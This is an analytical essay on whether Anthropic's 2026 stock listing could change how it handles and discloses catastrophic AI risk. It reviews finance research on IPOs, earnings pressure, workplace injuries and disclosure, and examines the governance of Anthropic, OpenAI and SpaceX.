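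Evidence from inside a company can help show whether it exaggerated a danger, even when later events can't. The case against McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate of losses rests on the company's own survey and the objections of researchers it had engaged, rather than a later count of losses. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a frightening launch announcement that its own test results did not support. Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex was a mild example, since it went further than OpenAI's safety report.

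A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The details of what a company asks for are more revealing. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to phase out CFCs when environmental regulators wanted ten, and it resisted limits on its own substitutes. If an AI developer calls for a ban on open models because they could help someone make a pathogen, it should accept equally strict limits on any closed model that gives the same help.

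## Does a stock listing change conduct, and can a company's charter prevent it?

Purdue misled doctors as a private company and Boeing misled the public as a listed one, but scandals like these can't show whether a listing makes such conduct more common. Researchers have compared the patents, investment, injuries, pollution and accounts of listed and private companies, but apparently not their statements about catastrophic risk.

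### Research after an IPO

Companies tend to list when they are growing fast and investors are eager to buy. A company that has just had its best year will probably do worse in the next few years whether or not it lists, so a before-and-after comparison can make an ordinary slowdown look like an effect of the listing. Private companies are also a poor comparison group, because most are small and would never consider an IPO.

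Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and completed it with others that filed and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because it had lost a big customer, which could also hurt its research. To separate the effect of listing from such problems, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index made a company more likely to withdraw, whatever its own prospects.

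Suppose 90% of companies complete their IPOs when the market rises and 70% do when it falls, and the patents of companies in the rising market later score 4 points lower on average. The two groups should be alike except that 20 in every 100 companies in the rising market listed only because it rose. If those 20 account for the whole gap, listing must have lowered their scores by an average of 20 points.

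Bernstein found that listing reduced the quality of companies' own patents by roughly 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive, although listed companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from others. The method fails if a falling market affects later research other than by deterring companies from listing, such as by making it harder for those that stay private to raise money.

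Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, matched listed and private American companies and found that, in industries that rely heavily on outside money, the listed companies had more and better patents. Few industries need more outside money than frontier AI, so this result may be the more relevant one. However, matching can't rule out that hidden differences between the companies, rather than listing, explain the result.

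Anthropic and OpenAI both filed in June 2026 and only Anthropic went ahead, which resembles Bernstein's comparison on a small scale. But Altman gave safety as a reason for waiting, so if OpenAI turned out to be more candid than Anthropic next year, worry about safety could have caused both the delay and the candour.

### Do shareholders make companies short-sighted?

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) used accounts from the 2000s to compare private American companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new investment opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which fits Stein's theory that managers sacrifice good investments to improve current earnings. However, the matched companies may still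 differ in ways the accounts don't show.

Later studies reached a different conclusion. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 American natural gas projects. Private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed companies did, and they sold expensive projects to listed companies, probably because they couldn't raise the money themselves. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman et al., 2021) used US tax returns, which cover private companies much more fully. It found that listed companies invested more, especially in research, and that companies devoted more of their investment to research after an IPO.

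Whether listing generally makes companies short-sighted is therefore unsettled. Even if listing increases an AI developer's research budget, the extra money could go to safety research or to building more powerful models faster.

### Injuries and pollution

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, examined whether pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts harms workers, using injury records that American workplaces had given the federal safety regulator. Companies that met or only just beat a forecast had injury rates about 5–15% higher than companies that missed or comfortably beat theirs. They had also increased workloads and cut spending that managers could easily postpone.

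Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have high injury rates, as they should have if having a lot of orders explained both higher profits and more accidents. A more serious problem for the study is that employers reported their own injuries, and some may have left injuries out. All the companies were listed, so the study can't show that private ones are safer.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) addresses that question more directly. After private equity firms took listed American companies private, injury rates fell a lot and stayed lower. Injury rates did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. This suggests that leaving the stock market helped, although the buyers chose which companies to acquire and changed other things about them.

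*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) examined American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur environmental penalties, after allowing for industry, location and other characteristics. But private companies with financial sponsors, such as private equity firms, did no better than listed ones. The study can't show how listing would have changed a particular company's conduct, because listed and private companies may differ in ways it didn't measure.

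The result for sponsored companies matters for AI because Anthropic had taken tens of billions of dollars from return-seeking investors before its IPO. If companies become less careful because of pressure from such investors, much of the damage could come before a listing.

Shive and Forster also found that listed companies with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership polluted less. Outside shareholders may therefore restrain a company as well as push it to cut corners. A charter that protects managers from shareholders weakens that restraint.

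### What companies tell investors before an offering

Research on accounts is closer to the question of honesty. *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) studied 1,649 American companies that listed between 1980 and 1992. It measured accruals, the part of reported profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash and that managers have some freedom to inflate. Over the next three years, the quarter of companies with the most aggressive accruals returned about 20% less to shareholders than the most conservative quarter. This is what one would expect if managers had exaggerated profits and investors found out later.

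A growing company can also have high accruals for honest reasons, such as selling more on credit. Armstrong, Foster and Taylor (2016), in *Abnormal Accruals in Newly Public Companies*, attributed newly public companies' high accruals mostly to ordinary use of the money from their IPOs. Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings*, had the advantage of studying British companies, which had to publish accounts while they were still private. They found that companies going public reported more cautiously, probably because auditors, regulators and the press were watching. The older finding is therefore weak evidence that companies generally mislead investors before an offering.

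*Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2012) uses software to compare the wording of successive drafts of American prospectuses. Companies whose drafts had stronger disclosure faced fewer lawsuits of every type studied. Setting a low offer price, which leaves buyers with less to complain about, reduced only suits over the prospectus itself. These results support the idea that companies write warnings partly to protect themselves. But the software measured how much companies disclosed, not whether it was true. Honest companies may also both disclose more and give people fewer reasons to sue.

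Warnings that protect a company can still be informative. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that American companies facing greater risk listed more risk factors in their annual reports and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Researchers can check this by measuring a company's debts or lawsuits, but they have no such measure for the chance that a future AI system escapes human control.

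### From injuries to extinction

The injury research is most relevant to decisions about testing. With 13.4 billion shares, one cent of annual earnings per share at Anthropic is about $134 million. If the company were one cent short of analysts' forecasts, an executive might look for savings in a testing programme or in safety researchers' computing power.

Injuries happen often, so a company that neglects workplace safety soon sees more of them and may pay more for insurance. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries where insurance premiums depended more on injury claims. A company that cuts its AI tests might see no harm for years, so earnings pressure could do more damage than the injury results suggest. But chief executives and governments watch a frontier model much more closely than they watch staffing in one warehouse, which could make it harder to neglect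 safety.

A company's statements may not change in the same way as its conduct. It could cut its tests and admit it, or run every test and describe the results vaguely. Neither the injury studies nor the pollution study examined whether companies were honest about the harm. The accounting studies did examine statements, but those were about earnings. Auditors check earnings but not a chief executive's estimate of the chance of extinction, and within a few years the cash received shows whether the reported earnings were real.

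The research therefore gives fairly good reason to worry that earnings pressure weakens precautions, but it offers very little evidence on whether a listing would make a company overstate or understate catastrophic risk.

### Who can remove whom at Anthropic?

Before the IPO, Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

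Anthropic's co-founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share owned by a company called Founder LLC. Its members are seven co-founders, and any four of them can decide how to vote, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If a majority can't agree, their votes follow the split among public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public investors could therefore decide a vote if the founders were divided. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' votes, but their special share lapses if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

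| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust |
| The other three directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of votes | The same shareholders |
| Trustees | The existing trustees | The other trustees can decline to renew a one-year term |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |

On paper, the trust is powerful. If Amodei insisted on releasing a model that the trust's four directors thought too dangerous, they could outvote the other directors and dismiss him. If the four hesitated, the trustees could replace them. Public shareholders could not dismiss Amodei or replace the trust's directors.

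In practice the trust has used its power unevenly. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. For several months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, which left the trust without a majority. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

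The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It influences the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

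The founders also have some influence over the trust. They helped select its first trustees. Trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing another trustee, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

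Employees other than the founders have a separate class of shares that carries no financial rights and votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees could use this power to stop trustees who were neglecting the mission. But many employees also own ordinary shares, so they might side with the founders against a trust that wanted an expensive pause.

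The trust's own rules have been hard to examine. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Just before the public filing in October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement that might limit how the trust picks directors.

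The balance of power will change as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company eventually, but thinks its membership suits general corporate governance better than AI safety. The four current trustees include a former head of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. They may be well qualified to notice when executives are hiding something, but less able to judge a technical argument that a model is safe.

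### Who could sue?

Anthropic's directors have to weigh interests besides profit, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty. Someone harmed by Claude couldn't sue to enforce it unless they owned enough shares.

The listing made such a suit much easier to bring. To sue, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares, which at Anthropic's offer price would cost about $22 billion. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Buying about 24,000 shares at $83 would let a wealthy safety campaigner sue the directors for neglecting humanity, or a hedge fund sue them for neglecting profits.

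Either would probably struggle to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest under these rules. The charter therefore gives directors who want to put safety first a good defence against angry investors, but it does little to force reluctant directors to do so.

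Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. This report could say more about catastrophic risk than the risk factors do, because it covers the company's effect on everyone else. The law doesn't require the company to have an outsider check the report, but investors could sue for securities fraud if the company used it to deceive them.

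### Control without indifference

The case for Anthropic's structure is that investors can't replace the people who decide how much risk to take or disclose. An activist fund can't win a board election against the founders, and a hostile bidder can't buy control. Investors who bought the shares also can't easily claim they weren't warned. Anthropic's filing said its governance could lead to decisions that conflict even with shareholders' "long-term financial interests", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. It also said the company had given up commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, to save computing power for its research and safety priorities.

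Research gives this argument some support. *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) found that American companies with more than one class of shares faced less short-term pressure than similar companies with a single class. For example, they had fewer investors who buy and sell quickly.

Investors don't seem to avoid such companies either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. But the extra votes may not have caused the success, since founders may be able to demand them only when their companies are especially promising. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the public benefit charter could lead some investors to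 discount the stock. Anthropic still priced its IPO above the proposed range.

But the founders still have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. When the share price fell by $9.73 on the morning of December 4, each founder's holding lost about $2.3 billion.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A 10% fall from the offer price would cost each of them about $400 million of what they plan to keep and $1.6 billion of what they plan to donate. A founder with billions left might hardly notice the first loss but care a great deal about the second if they hoped to fund vaccines or safety research. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Generous people can therefore want a high share price for unselfish reasons, and tell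 themselves that a softer warning would do more good.

Other executives have no special votes to protect them. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each on November 27, eight days after the listing, and sold them for about $75 million (Rao, 2026, *Form 4*, filed with the SEC). He still had more than 14 million shares and options, so each $1 change in the share price alters their value by more than $14 million. The sale doesn't show that Rao distorted anything, and it slightly reduces his reason to worry about the price.

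Too much insulation from shareholders can also do harm. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that chief executives were paid more and made worse acquisitions as insiders' share of the votes rose further above their share of the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes but own only about an eighth of the shares. If they became overconfident about safety, only the trust, not public shareholders, could correct them.

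### The need for money

Anthropic doesn't need to please investors immediately. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the year after September 2026.

Anthropic's total commitments are much larger, though, at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It will have to pay for most of this from future revenue, loans or new shares. To raise $100 billion, it would need to issue about 1.2 billion shares at $83 each, or 2 billion at $50. The founders would keep their majority of votes in either case, but they and the other existing shareholders would own less of the company at the lower price. The founders therefore have a reason to care about the share price even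 if nobody can outvote them.

Lenders and suppliers can apply pressure without votes. Google owns non-voting shares, but its agreement with Anthropic lets it tie funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after it bought shares alongside the IPO. If Anthropic paused a model and missed a target, it could lose both sales and funding. Zinner cautions that such contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

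This need for money would exist even without a listing, and public markets may ease it. A company that can sell shares to millions of investors depends less on any one of them, while a private company with the same bills might have to accept stricter terms from a single large backer.

### Has Anthropic's culture changed?

Anthropic also has to keep its staff, many of whom it pays partly in shares. If the share price fell by half, it would need to give them twice as many shares to offer the same pay. Bernstein's results also suggest that the people who leave after an IPO may be the ones a company most needs. If the researchers most worried about catastrophic risk sold their shares and left Anthropic, fewer people inside would object to a misleading statement.

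Some critics think Anthropic's culture was already changing. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke at the protest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

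An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. The company, the spokesperson said, remained true to its vision of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". Daniela Amodei had said at the Nasdaq ceremony that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart.

The dispute is poor evidence that the listing changed Anthropic. Most of the company's growth came before November, and Coxon also resigned before then. Adler never worked there, and he co-founded an organization that sets safety standards for AI companies. The former employees are in a better position to know, but Nolan doesn't name them, and five people can't represent a staff of thousands. The spokesperson's reply contains nothing an outsider could check.

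An anonymous staff survey would give us more information. Anthropic could ask employees each year whether they feel able to delay a launch over safety, then compare the answers of people who joined before and after the IPO. It would also need to track who left, because the average answers could stay reassuring if the most worried people had left.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's formal safeguards are in some ways stronger than Anthropic's, although OpenAI is still private. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. That answers the question Frazier raised about Anthropic, at least on paper.

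However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation has tried to keep the two boards partly separate. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

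Musk alone controls SpaceX's board, while Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and share power with a trust. Shareholders couldn't stop Musk from publishing a frightening test result from xAI or make him publish one he wanted to hide.

Employees and investors can overcome a board's formal power even at a company with no publicly traded shares. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which neither group had the right to vote out, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model.
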